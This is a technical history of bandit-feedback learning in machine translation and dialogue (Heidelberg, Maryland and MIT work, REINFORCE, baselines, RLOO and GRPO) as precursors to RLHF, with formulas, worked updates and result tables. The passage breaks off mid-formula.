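# Learning from human bandit feedback in machine translation and dialogue before OpenAI's 2019 fine-tuning of language models

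## Bandit feedback, translation systems and the parts of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of the text it produces. It became famous at the end of 2022, when OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT this way. RLHF is now one of several stages of training, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* roughly as follows. Developers first use imitation to teach a pretrained model to answer questions. They then use RLHF and related methods for preferences that are hard to write down as rules, and then add reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

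In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a large pretrained language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In the announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI wrote that earlier work on learning human preferences had focused on simple simulated environments (Atari games and robotics tasks). That accurately describes the research OpenAI was building on, but it omits two academic groups that had worked with language, both of which the paper cites. Researchers at Heidelberg University had spent several years training translation systems on scores for the systems' own translations, and a group at MIT had trained chatbots on signs of approval in users' replies.

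### One score and no answer key

The Heidelberg researchers called their setting bandit learning, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates and pulls one arm per round. Each payout is evidence about that machine only. To do well, the gambler has to use some pulls on machines that might pay better (exploration) and the rest on the one that has paid best so far (exploitation).

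When a website shows a visitor an advert, it records whether the visitor clicks, but it can't tell whether they would have clicked on a different one. Feedback that covers only the option chosen is called bandit feedback. The site can learn a new advert's click rate only by showing it, which means not showing one with a better record. *Bandit structured prediction for learning from partial feedback in statistical machine translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2015) applied this kind of learning to translation. Its system produces one translation and receives a score for it, but sees neither a correct translation nor scores for the alternatives. The problem is called a contextual bandit when the choice depends on something known beforehand, such as who the visitor is or which sentence needs translating.

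Translation systems usually learn by supervised learning from reference translations, which professionals have written in advance. A training program can use a reference to compute the error of any output, including outputs the system never produced. Corrections by translators, known as post-edits, are another rich source of training data. But Sokolov and colleagues considered post-edits too expensive and too dependent on skilled people. The slides for their talk add that there are few post-edits to learn from, that it is unclear how an edit maps onto the operations inside the system, and that someone listening to a simultaneous translation has no time to correct anything. They did not expect learning from a score alone to beat learning from full references, but wanted a method that works where references do not exist.

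The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the policy, written π(y | x), and is a probability distribution over outputs y given an input x. Training aims for a policy whose outputs receive the highest average reward, r(x, y). (The early Heidelberg papers mostly use a loss, which is a reward with the sign reversed.) Reinforcement learning generally deals with long chains of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation* (Kreutzer, 2020), a doctoral thesis from the Heidelberg group, treats bandit learning as the reduced case with a single step. Translation can be treated either way, with the whole sentence as one action or with each word as an action and the reward arriving only after the last.

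### Cheap ratings, expensive sentences

The case for ratings was that they were faster and cheaper to collect than translations. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* that a bilingual reader can judge a translation much faster than write one. People with less skill can also give ratings, perhaps even people who speak only one of the languages. A company that already offers translations can collect ratings from its users for free. Facebook, for example, was then showing readers a row of five stars under machine-translated posts. Kreutzer mentions a similar interface at eBay, but says outsiders could not tell whether either company used the stars to improve its system.

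A rating takes little effort to collect partly because it contains little information. Two stars out of five, for example, do not show which word was wrong. In *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback for text generation, Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023) warn that reducing a complex text to one number can be hard and ill-defined, and that different people give different numbers. They find that rankings of several outputs tend to be easier to collect. It is plausible that each rating takes little effort, but only experiments with real raters could show how much effort a given improvement requires.

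A translation system also has far more options than an advertiser, who chooses from a limited stock of adverts. It chooses among sentences, which have many linked parts, so the Heidelberg papers speak of structured prediction. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a sentence of twenty words with a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000 to the power of 20 possible outputs, or about 10^94. The learner tests one of them, and nearly all of the others are gibberish. Experiments of the time in which people trained a learning system directly had far fewer options. Kreutzer cites a virtual dog with five possible actions and an Atari bowling game with four.

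A system could never try all 10^94 possible outputs, but it can still learn because the outputs share words and phrases, and the model computes all their probabilities from the same set of weights. A score for one sentence therefore also shifts the probabilities of many related sentences. Starting with a trained system also helps a great deal. The usual practice was to train a passable system on whatever references were available, and only then to improve it with bandit feedback. Such a system already puts most of its probability on sensible sentences, so the one output it tests is usually worth testing.

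### The translation systems and how researchers scored them

This work uses two generations of technology. The older is statistical machine translation, best known in its phrase-based form. A phrase-based system cuts the source sentence into short runs of words, looks up possible translations of each in a large table extracted from existing translations, and puts the pieces together in a plausible order. It scores each candidate translation y of a source sentence x on features φ(x, y), such as its fluency according to a separate model of the target language. The overall score is a weighted sum of these features, and the probability of a candidate is p(y | x) = exp(w · φ(x, y)) / Z(x), where w holds the weights and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Learning from feedback means adjusting w. In the simplest version, the system keeps its list of best candidates for each sentence, and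 the new weights only re-rank them.

Neural machine translation replaces the table and the hand-designed features with one large network. An encoder turns the source sentence into vectors of numbers. A decoder then writes the translation from left to right, and at each position computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the source and the words it has already written. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen words gives the probability of the whole translation. Ordinary training adjusts all the network's weights at once to make the reference translations more probable. The Heidelberg experiments of 2015 and 2016 used statistical systems, and from 2017 the group worked mainly with neural ones. The later experiments are closer to RLHF because neural translation systems work much like modern language models. Both produce text one word (or piece of a word) at a time from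 a probability distribution.

To measure progress both generations relied on BLEU, an automatic score that Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. BLEU compares a translation with a reference by counting shared word sequences. Let p₁ be the share of the translation's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its word pairs, and so on up to sequences of four. Then

BLEU = 100 × min(1, exp(1 − r/c)) × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

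where c is the length of the translation and r that of the reference. The middle factor lowers the score of translations that are too short, which could otherwise do well by containing only a few safe words. (Kreutzer's thesis states this penalty the other way round, as falling on long translations.) Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, and some papers print it as a fraction of one.

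BLEU is a crude measure of single sentences. Suppose the reference is "heavy thunderstorm over the capital" and the system writes "a violent storm above the capital". Two of its six words match and one of its five word pairs, but no three-word sequence does, so the product, and the score of a good translation, is zero. Researchers who need sentence-level scores therefore smooth the formula, for example by replacing zero counts with a small number. Smoothing does not help BLEU recognise paraphrases, which is the more serious problem. Fernandes and colleagues report that metrics of this kind often fail to track human judgments of quality, particularly once someone has optimised a system for them.

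Most of the translation experiments involve domain adaptation, which means fitting a system trained on one kind of text to another. Large collections of translated text exist for parliamentary debates, news commentary and patents, but people also want translations of talks and product listings, where a system trained on parliamentary speech does worse. The usual way of adapting it requires reference translations from the new domain. Bandit feedback could replace these with scores from people who read the new kind of text. In a typical Heidelberg experiment, researchers trained a French–English system on proceedings of the European Parliament and then adapted it to news commentary or TED talks. Sokolov and colleagues also saw this as a trial run for personalised translation, in which a general system gradually adjusts to one user.

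Most of these experiments used simulated feedback instead of real users. The researchers took a text that already had reference translations, hid the references from the learner, scored each output against them with BLEU or a similar measure, and gave the learner only the score. This was standard in bandit research, and a simulated rater is free, instant and unaffected by fatigue. Kreutzer adds that learning online, with an update after every rating, would require real people to respond in real time. The group therefore confined its online studies to simulation and used human feedback only where it could first collect the feedback in a log. Success with a simulated rater shows that the algorithm can learn from a single number per sentence, but not whether it can learn from human ratings.

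### What RLHF consists of

Five working parts make up RLHF in the form that OpenAI applied to language in 2019.

- A pretrained generator, which can already write fluent text before any human judges it.
- Human judgments of the generator's own outputs, as opposed to model answers that people have written.
- A reward model, which developers train on those judgments to predict the reward of outputs that nobody has judged.
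- Reinforcement learning of the generator, now called the policy, against the reward model's predictions.
- A restraint on drift, which stops the policy from moving too far from its pretrained version.

RLHF uses a reward model because reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can supply. For each task, Ziegler and colleagues used two million outputs in training, but only 5,000 human judgments for the simpler tasks and 60,000 for the harder ones. The policy is restrained because the reward model is only an estimate, reliable only for text resembling what people have judged. An unrestrained policy will find strange text that the reward model scores too highly. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities depart from those of the pretrained model ρ. Training then maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β · KL(π, ρ), where r is now the reward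 model's prediction and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Put this way, RLHF looks much like the Heidelberg group's work. The model receives a prompt, produces one complete answer and gets one score for it, and the answer has no influence on the next prompt. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning researchers call this single-step structure a bandit problem. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) likewise write in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that many RLHF methods treat the task as a contextual bandit. OpenAI's labellers, however, chose the best of four outputs, which is a comparison and so not bandit feedback in the strict sense. The reward model later supplies the single score for a single output.

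An earlier system could resemble OpenAI's and still have only some of the five parts. It might learn from human ratings without a reward model, or have a KL penalty but no ratings. Judging how close the academic systems came to OpenAI's therefore requires comparing them part by part.

### Who did what, and when

The Heidelberg work came from Stefan Riezler's group in computational linguistics, with Artem Sokolov and Julia Kreutzer as the main first authors. The relevant papers date from 2015 to 2018. Sokolov, Riezler and Tanguy Urvoy of Orange Labs presented the first at Machine Translation Summit XV in Miami (30 October to 3 November 2015). *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback* (2016), by Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, added new algorithms, including one that learns from relative preferences, and tested them on language tasks besides translation. In 2017 the group moved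 to neural systems and ran a public competition on bandit learning for translation with Amazon. All of this work used simulated feedback. In 2018 the group published two papers that used feedback from people, one on ratings and clicks from eBay customers and one on how reliable human ratings are. Looking back in 2020, Kreutzer knew of no earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback in machine translation. Nguyen and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, published their study of simulated raters in 2017.

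The main MIT paper came much later. Natasha Jaques and colleagues posted *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) on 30 June 2019 and revised it on 8 July. A conference version, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, followed in 2020. OpenAI announced its results on 19 September 2019, less than twelve weeks after the MIT paper was first posted. The MIT chatbots' KL penalty is older, however. Ziegler and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 paper by Jaques and others as well as to the chatbots.

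## Updating a translation model from one score per output

Sokolov and colleagues called their 2015 algorithm Bandit Structured Prediction. It starts from a statistical translation system that already works and adjusts the weights w of that system's log-linear model after every scored translation.

1. The system receives a source sentence x.
2. It samples a translation ỹ from its own distribution p(y | x), so a candidate with probability 0.3 comes up three times in ten.
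3. A rater returns a loss Δ(ỹ) between 0, for a perfect translation, and 1.
4. The system changes its weights:

w ← w − γ · Δ(ỹ) · (φ(x, ỹ) − E[φ(x, y)])

Here γ is the learning rate, φ(x, ỹ) is the feature vector of the sampled translation, and E[φ(x, y)] is the average feature vector over all candidates, weighted by their probabilities. The bracket measures how the sampled translation differs from the average. If the translation is more fluent than average but the rater gives it a loss of 0.9 because it gets the meaning wrong, the update lowers the weight on fluency. A loss of 0.1 would lower the weight one ninth as much, and a loss of 0 would leave it unchanged.

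The sampling in step 2 also controls how much the system explores, so no separate setting is needed. The system tries many candidates when its probabilities are spread widely, and mostly repeats the most probable ones when its probabilities are concentrated on a few.

### Why one sample is enough on average

Training aims to minimise the average loss over all sentences and all translations:

J(w) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y p(y | x) Δ(y)

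where p(x) is the probability of meeting sentence x. The gradient of J is the direction in which the average loss rises fastest, so training should step the opposite way. Computing it exactly would take the loss of every possible translation, which nobody has. In a log-linear model, however, the gradient of a translation's probability has a simple form, p(y | x) · (φ(x, y) − E[φ(x, y)]). Substituting this into J gives

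∇J = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y p(y | x) · Δ(y) · (φ(x, y) − E[φ(x, y)])

The factor p(x) · p(y | x) is the probability that the system receives x and then samples y. Averaging the update in step 4 over many rounds with the same weights would therefore give the true gradient (times −γ), which makes each update an unbiased estimate. Any single estimate can still be far off, and most of the later work on this algorithm deals with that noise.

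Sokolov and colleagues also proved that the algorithm converges, using a theorem that Polyak and Tsypkin published in 1973. The proof needs bounded features and a shrinking learning rate, such as 1/t in round t. The rates must add up to infinity, so that the weights can move any distance, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise fades. Under these conditions the gradient goes to zero. Since J averages over every sentence the source could produce, the guarantee covers new sentences as well as the training data.

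The guarantee does not ensure the best weights, because J is not convex and a point with zero gradient may be a mediocre local minimum or a saddle point. The proof also assumes that the sentences keep coming from the same distribution, and it does not limit how many rounds convergence may take. It doesn't cover the quality of the translations that users would see while the system learns, either. Bandit theory usually studies this through regret, the reward a learner forgoes compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Later work extended that framework to structured outputs. For example, *Bandit and Delayed Feedback in Online Structured Prediction* (2025) does this and also treats feedback that arrives late.

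### The reranking test

The researchers adapted a French–English phrase-based system, built from 1.6 million sentence pairs of European Parliament proceedings, to news commentary. The learner could only re-rank the system's 5,000 best candidates for each sentence, by changing 15 feature weights. The simulated rater returned 1 − BLEU, with BLEU smoothed for single sentences. The learner went through 43,194 sentences up to 100 times, so it could receive more than four million scores.

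| System | Feedback from the new domain | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | None | 0.2579 |
| Bandit Structured Prediction | One score per round | 0.2705 |
| Dueling bandits | One comparison per round | 0.2731 |
| In-domain system | 1,057 sentences with references | 0.2854 |

Learning from scores alone closed a little under half of the gap between the original system and the in-domain system tuned on references, a real success for a learner that never saw a correct translation. But the in-domain system needed only 1,057 reference translations to set the same 15 weights, and it still beat a learner with access to millions of scores. If people had supplied those scores, each would have had to be extremely cheap to compete with references. The comparison somewhat disadvantages ratings, because a thousand references are a lot of data for setting only 15 weights.

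The dueling-bandit method, which the researchers adapted from Yue and Joachims (2009), learns from comparisons. In each round it copies the current weights and shifts the copy slightly in a random direction. It then translates the sentence with both sets of weights and receives feedback on which translation is better. If the copy's translation is better, the weights move in that direction; otherwise they stay the same. This method scored 0.26 points higher (on the 0-to-100 scale) than learning from single scores, and learned faster and more smoothly. Sokolov and colleagues suggested that a comparison is easier to learn from because sentence-level BLEU is erratic, and the learner does not have to rely on its exact value. They also called the comparison between the two methods skewed, since judging two translations takes twice as much work as judging one.

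### Comparisons and faster learning in 2016

A year later the group wrote that the 2015 algorithm learned too slowly to use with real people, and that absolute scores were arguably harder to get from people than comparisons. *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback* therefore added two objectives. *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016) analysed how fast each converges.

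The pairwise objective samples two translations in each round. One, yᵢ, comes from the model as it stands. The other, yⱼ, comes from the same model with the sign of every weight reversed, so it is likely to be a translation the model considers bad. The probability of the pair is

p(yᵢ, yⱼ | x) = p_w(yᵢ | x) · p₋w(yⱼ | x)

The rater then says which is better. If the rater prefers yᵢ, the model was right and is not updated. If the rater prefers yⱼ, the loss is 1, and the update has the same form as before, with the difference φ(x, yᵢ) − φ(x, yⱼ) in place of the features of a single translation. (In another version, the loss is the size of the difference in quality.) The idea is that such a mistake is very informative, because the model has put a bad translation well ahead of a good one.

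Unlike dueling bandits, this method still estimates a gradient. That matters because a method that tries random directions needs more rounds as the number of weights grows, and some of the 2016 translation systems had around 200,000 active features. The comparisons also update the translation system directly, whereas in the group's later work a Bradley–Terry model first turned comparisons into scores.

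The other new objective, cross-entropy, is convex for log-linear models, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. But the update divides by the probability of the sampled translation, so an improbable sample can cause a very large update, and the researchers had to cap the effect.

In theory, cross-entropy should converge fastest. The number of rounds needed to reach a target accuracy ε grows in proportion to 1/ε for cross-entropy (at best, with a standard penalty on large weights), but to 1/ε² for the other two objectives. The two papers tested all three with simulated feedback. The table gives the final score and, in brackets, the number of rounds to the best result on held-out data.

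| Task | Single scores | Comparisons | Cross-entropy | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU, higher is better) | 0.267 (370,000) | 0.273 (115,000) | 0.271 (281,000) | 0.283 |
| Finding noun phrases (F1, higher is better) | 0.923 (7.5m) | 0.914 (4.7m) | 0.891 (5.9m) | 0.935 |
| Reading handwriting (error, lower is better) | 0.261 (14.4m) | 0.332 (9.3m) | 0.257 (37.9m) | 0.099 |
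| Classifying news texts (error, lower is better) | 0.031 (2.0m) | 0.083 (0.5m) | 0.035 (1.1m) | 0.040 |

The translation system in the top row started at 0.265 and translated each sentence afresh after every update. Comparisons needed the fewest rounds on all four tasks, contrary to the prediction. *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* attributes this to constants that the theoretical rates leave out, including the variance of the gradient estimates. On the translation task, the measured variance was about 0.00004 for comparisons, 0.0003 for single scores and 35 for cross-entropy, which is enough noise to make a better theoretical rate of little use.

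The advantage of comparisons is less clear than it appears from the round counts. A run can stop early because it has peaked at a poor result, and on text classification the comparison learner ended with nearly three times the error of the single-score learner. Each comparison also involves two outputs, so 9.3 million comparisons on handwriting would mean looking at 18.6 million outputs, more than the single-score learner needed. Comparisons did best on translation, with 230,000 outputs to read instead of 370,000 and a higher final BLEU. But those comparisons were simulated using BLEU scores, so they were always consistent, and human raters can't be expected to match that.

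### REINFORCE in a neural translation system

Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, moved the method to neural networks. A neural system has no hand-designed features to compare with their average, so they wrote the update in a more general form. Using rewards instead of losses, it is

θ ← θ + γ · r(x, ỹ) · ∇ log p(ỹ | x)

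where θ stands for all the weights of the network. This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The gradient of log p(ỹ | x) points in the direction that makes the sampled translation more probable, and the reward decides how far to go. For a log-linear model this gradient is exactly φ(x, ỹ) − E[φ(x, y)]. So the 2015 algorithm was already REINFORCE, applied to a simpler model.

The decoder samples a translation by drawing each word at random, according to the probabilities it assigns, until it draws an end-of-sentence marker. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, as in ordinary training. In effect, the system trains on its own output as if it were a reference translation, with the reward scaling the update.

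The update applies the same reward to every word, even if nine are right and one is wrong, so the model can learn which word was wrong only by trying other translations. Nguyen and colleagues, working at the same time, addressed this with an actor-critic method, in which a second network, the critic, predicts the reward from partial translations.

Ranzato and colleagues had already used REINFORCE in 2016 to train neural translation systems directly for a high BLEU score. They had reference translations and combined REINFORCE with ordinary training on them, whereas Kreutzer and colleagues gave their learner only a score for each output.

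#### The reward baseline

BLEU and similar rewards are never negative. Plain REINFORCE therefore makes every sampled translation more probable, including the bad ones. Learning still works on average, because good translations get larger pushes and the probabilities must add up to one, but it is a noisy way to learn. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward:

θ ← θ + γ · (r(x, ỹ) − b) · ∇ log p(ỹ | x)

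Kreutzer and colleagues used the average of all rewards so far. A translation that scores below this average now becomes less probable.

Subtracting a baseline b from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, provided that b does not depend on which translation the system samples. The baseline adds −b · ∇ log p(y | x) to each estimate, and the average of this term over all translations is −b · Σ_y p(y | x) · ∇ log p(y | x). Since p · ∇ log p equals ∇p, the sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always one.

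The same algebra explains why maximising BLEU and minimising 1 − BLEU produce different sampled updates, even though they seem to be the same task. Kreutzer discusses this difference in her thesis. With BLEU as a reward, the system moves towards good translations and worthless ones cause no update, whereas with 1 − BLEU as a loss, it moves away from bad translations and perfect ones cause no update. Minimising 1 − BLEU is REINFORCE with a baseline fixed at 1. Kreutzer found that the reward worked better for neural systems and the loss for log-linear ones.

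#### A worked update

Suppose a model has three candidate translations, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It computes these probabilities from three scores by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials (the softmax function). The model samples B, and the rater gives it a reward of 0.4.

The gradient of log p(B) is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for B's score. For each other score it is minus that candidate's probability, so −0.5 for A and −0.2 for C. With the learning rate set to 1 for simplicity, the update multiplies these gradients by the reward, or by the reward minus the baseline.

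| | A | B (sampled) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Change in score, no baseline (× 0.4) | −0.20 | +0.28 | −0.08 |
| Probability after | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Change in score, baseline 0.6 (× −0.2) | +0.10 | −0.14 | +0.04 |
| Probability after | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Without a baseline, B becomes almost as probable as A, although 0.4 may be a poor reward. With a baseline of 0.6, the factor is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which reverses every sign, so B loses probability and the other outputs gain it, even though nobody has scored them in this round.

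Now suppose that A would have earned 0.8 and C 0.4. The average reward is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.6, which is why 0.6 is a sensible baseline. Without it, the change in A's score is +0.40 when the system samples A, and −0.20 when it samples B or C. Each happens half the time, so the average is +0.10. With the baseline, the change is +0.10 whichever candidate the system samples. The average is the same and, for A's score, the noise has gone. (Some remains for B and C, and no baseline removes all of it in a real system.)

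The example also shows why a confident system learns slowly. If B had a probability of 0.99, its factor would be 0.01 instead of 0.7, and even an excellent reward would change very little. The largest updates come from improbable translations that receive high rewards, but the system has to sample them first.

#### Gains on news and TED talks

Kreutzer and colleagues again started from a French–English system trained on parliamentary proceedings, and adapted it to news commentary (40,000 training sentences) and TED talks (153,000). The simulated reward was GLEU, a metric similar to BLEU but designed for single sentences. These are the BLEU results, on the 0-to-100 scale, for the systems that build rare words from smaller pieces.

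| System | News commentary | TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 27.20 | 24.35 |
| Comparisons | 28.99 | 24.59 |
| Single scores, no baseline | 30.09 | 28.54 |
| Single scores, average-reward baseline | 31.28 | 30.24 |
| Further training on references | 33.31 | 36.23 |

The best gains were 4.08 points on news and 5.89 on TED talks, far larger than those of the statistical systems. The gain on news was about two thirds of what was possible with references, and the gain on TED talks was about half. The baseline, which only requires keeping a running average, contributed 1.2 points of the gain on news and 1.7 on TED talks.

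All of these results came from large amounts of simulated feedback. The best news system used about 755,000 scores, or nearly 19 for every training sentence. The metric used for training was also closely related to the one used for evaluation, and both were computed from reference translations.

Training on scores hurt the system's performance on its original domain less than training on references did. After adaptation to TED talks, BLEU on parliamentary text fell from 31.81 to 23.39 for the system trained on references, but only to 29.84 for the one trained on scores with a baseline. Nothing in the objective discouraged drift, so the smaller drop may be partly because the system trained on scores had also adapted less to the new domain.

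The pairwise method had done very well on statistical translation, but its results here were disappointing. It gained up to 1.79 points on news, but its four variants gained only 0.20 to 0.26 on TED talks, which was not statistically significant. It reached its best result after far fewer rounds, but that speed is of little use when the improvement is so small.

The bad translation in the pair is hard to produce. In a log-linear model, reversing the weights reverses the ranking of whole sentences. A neural decoder ranks one word at a time, and drawing every word from the reversed ranking produces gibberish unrelated to the source. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore picked one random position, drew the word there from the reversed ranking, and drew the rest in the normal way. The resulting sentence is still fairly fluent, but Kreutzer points out that the pair probabilities, as they computed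 them, no longer form a proper probability distribution. The system also probably learned little from many of these comparisons, since it already ranked the odd word low.

#### A harder test with Amazon

The competition that the group ran with Amazon in 2017 was closer to real use, although the feedback was still simulated. Systems trained mostly on parliamentary proceedings, news and web text translated German product descriptions into English. They received each sentence once, one at a time, and got a sentence-level BLEU score for the one translation they submitted. The organisers added up these scores over the whole run, so a system gave up points whenever it tried out a poor translation in order to learn.

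Kreutzer reports that the group's neural REINFORCE system collected a total score of 237,663, which was 7% more than the same kind of system collected without learning (222,066). A version with a control variate, a type of noise-reducing correction that includes the reward baseline, collected only 212,703. All three statistical systems that learned online scored lower than the statistical system that did not. The highest total among the competitors, 248,333, went to a University of Maryland system that did not learn from the scores. Its developers had chosen training text beforehand that resembled the product descriptions. A neural system trained on the hidden references would have collected 780,580.

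These results are a reason for caution about the gains on news and TED talks, where the learner could revisit each sentence many times and its bad guesses were not counted against it. When bad guesses did count and each sentence came only once, the benefit of learning from scores barely outweighed the losses from exploration.

### The return of REINFORCE

The first developers to apply RLHF to language models mostly used a more elaborate algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action. It trains a critic to predict the eventual reward from the text so far and uses that prediction as a baseline for each token. It also limits how far the policy can move in one update. The critic is usually a network about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation.

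In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, including Kreutzer, argued that most of this was unnecessary. They cited the 2017 translation papers by Kreutzer's group and by Nguyen and colleagues for the idea of treating a whole response as one action. They saw no need to split a response into steps, because the reward model scores only finished responses and adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome, the longer text.

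Researchers had long avoided REINFORCE in language tasks because its updates were noisy. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that these problems arose in systems with a random or weak start. A pretrained language model puts nearly all its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates vary less. The team trained models of about 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to act as helpful and harmless assistants, then had GPT-4 compare their outputs with reference responses. The figures are the percentage of comparisons each method won.

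| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Assistant (Pythia) | Assistant (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Token by token, without PPO's additions | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with average-reward baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO with four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

REINFORCE with a running average, essentially the method of 2017, beat PPO in all three tests, though no human judged any of the responses. Treating the response as one action seems to account for little of the difference, since the token-by-token method in the second row did nearly as well. Most of the improvement came from dropping PPO's other components. The large gap on the assistant task is somewhat suspect, because PPO's Llama model wrote responses of only 16.5 tokens on average, against 47.2 for REINFORCE, and PPO may have performed worse than it could have.

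The best method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each. A running average mixes easy and difficult inputs, so a hard sentence may score below it however well the system translates it, and the update then discourages even the best translation. RLOO avoids this by comparing each translation only with others of the same sentence. However, it needs several scores per prompt, so it is no longer bandit learning in the strict sense. Users would find it tedious to rate four translations of every sentence, but a reward model can score four responses automatically.

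Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced by Shao and colleagues in 2024, works in a similar way. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's limit on large changes. GRPO became famous in early 2025 as the method behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), open-source developers then largely abandoned critics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes GRPO as widely used for reasoning models. Some of this work also still treats a response as one action. For example, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) writes the GRPO formula with the probability of the whole response and a single reward for it.

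It is unclear how much of this success is due to the baseline. *CATPO* (2026) cites evidence that simpler REINFORCE-style baselines can match or exceed GRPO, whose reward normalisation introduces its own biases. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that a group average is generally a poor substitute for a critic in other areas of reinforcement learning, and that both PPO and plain REINFORCE work surprisingly well on language models. It concludes that baseline design cannot fully explain the success. This fits the argument in *Back to Basics* that a strong pretrained model makes learning easier for any of these methods.

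Critics have been coming back into use. In the experiments in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, PPO generally outperformed GRPO when each update used a small batch of responses. With larger batches, GRPO matched PPO or outperformed the versions that relied heavily on the critic. This is because a larger batch averages out random noise, the main weakness of methods without a critic, but does not correct a critic's systematic errors.

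## Simulated raters and the doubt about what caused the gains

The translation experiments of 2015 to 2017 used simulated raters, nearly always a sentence-level version of BLEU. Human raters would hardly have been practical. At ten seconds per rating, one person would have needed about 2,100 hours to produce the 755,000 scores behind the best result on news, and as long again for each additional variant being compared.

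But simulating feedback with BLEU made the problem easier. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that all the work they knew of on bandit structured prediction assumed the system received exactly the score it should maximise. People's ratings would be coarser than BLEU and vary between raters, and they might be consistently too harsh or too kind. A system can also raise its BLEU score without translating any better. According to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), the developers of one system reported in 2016 that reinforcement learning had improved its BLEU score, but that human evaluation did not reflect the gain.

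### Making BLEU behave more like a person

In the abstract of the Maryland paper, Nguyen and colleagues call translation a natural candidate for "reinforcement learning from human feedback", two years before OpenAI applied that method to a large language model. All the feedback in their experiments was simulated. They distorted BLEU scores to resemble human ratings and tested whether the system could still learn from them.

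In their actor-critic method, the critic is a network of the same general design as the translation model (the actor). The update is

θ ← θ + γ · Σₜ (R(ŷ) − V(ŷ₍<t₎)) · ∇ log p(ŷₜ | ŷ₍<t₎, x)

where R(ŷ) is the score of the finished translation, ŷₜ is its t-th word, and V(ŷ₍<t₎) is the critic's prediction of the final score just before that word. This is REINFORCE with a separate baseline for each word. Suppose that a translation scores 0.3, and that the critic predicted 0.5 after three words but only 0.25 after the fourth. The fourth word gets a factor of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and becomes less probable, while the fifth gets 0.3 − 0.25 = +0.05. The blame falls on the word that spoiled the translation, provided that the critic's predictions are any good.

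The critic learns from the same scores as the actor, by reducing the squared difference between its prediction at each position and the final score. The researchers first tried a critic that estimated the value of every possible next word, which had worked for others who had reference translations and a reward after each word. It failed with only one score per sentence. Such a critic tends to overestimate words that the system rarely tries, and it has to estimate values for 50,000 words at every position, which is much harder than predicting a single number.

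The German and Chinese data came from transcripts of TED talks. The researchers trained each system on about 190,000 sentences with references, then trained it for one pass over about 165,000 sentences with only a score for each translation. The table shows the results with undistorted BLEU as the rater, and compares them with one pass of ordinary training on the references for the same sentences.

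| | Before | Gain from scores | Gain from references |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, per-sentence BLEU | 38.26 | +2.82 | +0.07 |
| German–English, held-out BLEU | 24.94 | +1.82 | +1.48 |
| Chinese–English, per-sentence BLEU | 32.79 | +1.08 | +0.36 |
| Chinese–English, held-out BLEU | 13.73 | +0.86 | +1.18 |

Per-sentence BLEU is the average score of the translations that the system sampled while learning. Held-out BLEU is the usual measure over a whole test set of new sentences. Scores appear far more useful than references when measured by per-sentence BLEU. This is largely because the systems had already seen over 95% of these sentences with their references in supervised training, according to a footnote in the paper, so training on the references again could teach them little.

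The overlap also inflates the starting point. After a single pass of supervised training, the German system scored 19.15 per sentence and 19.63 on held-out text. Full training raised the per-sentence score by 19 points but the held-out score by only 5, which looks like memorisation. The modest held-out gains are therefore the better evidence.

#### Three kinds of imperfect rater

The first distortion makes the ratings coarse. If s is the BLEU score as a fraction of one, the system receives

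s′ = round(g · s) / g

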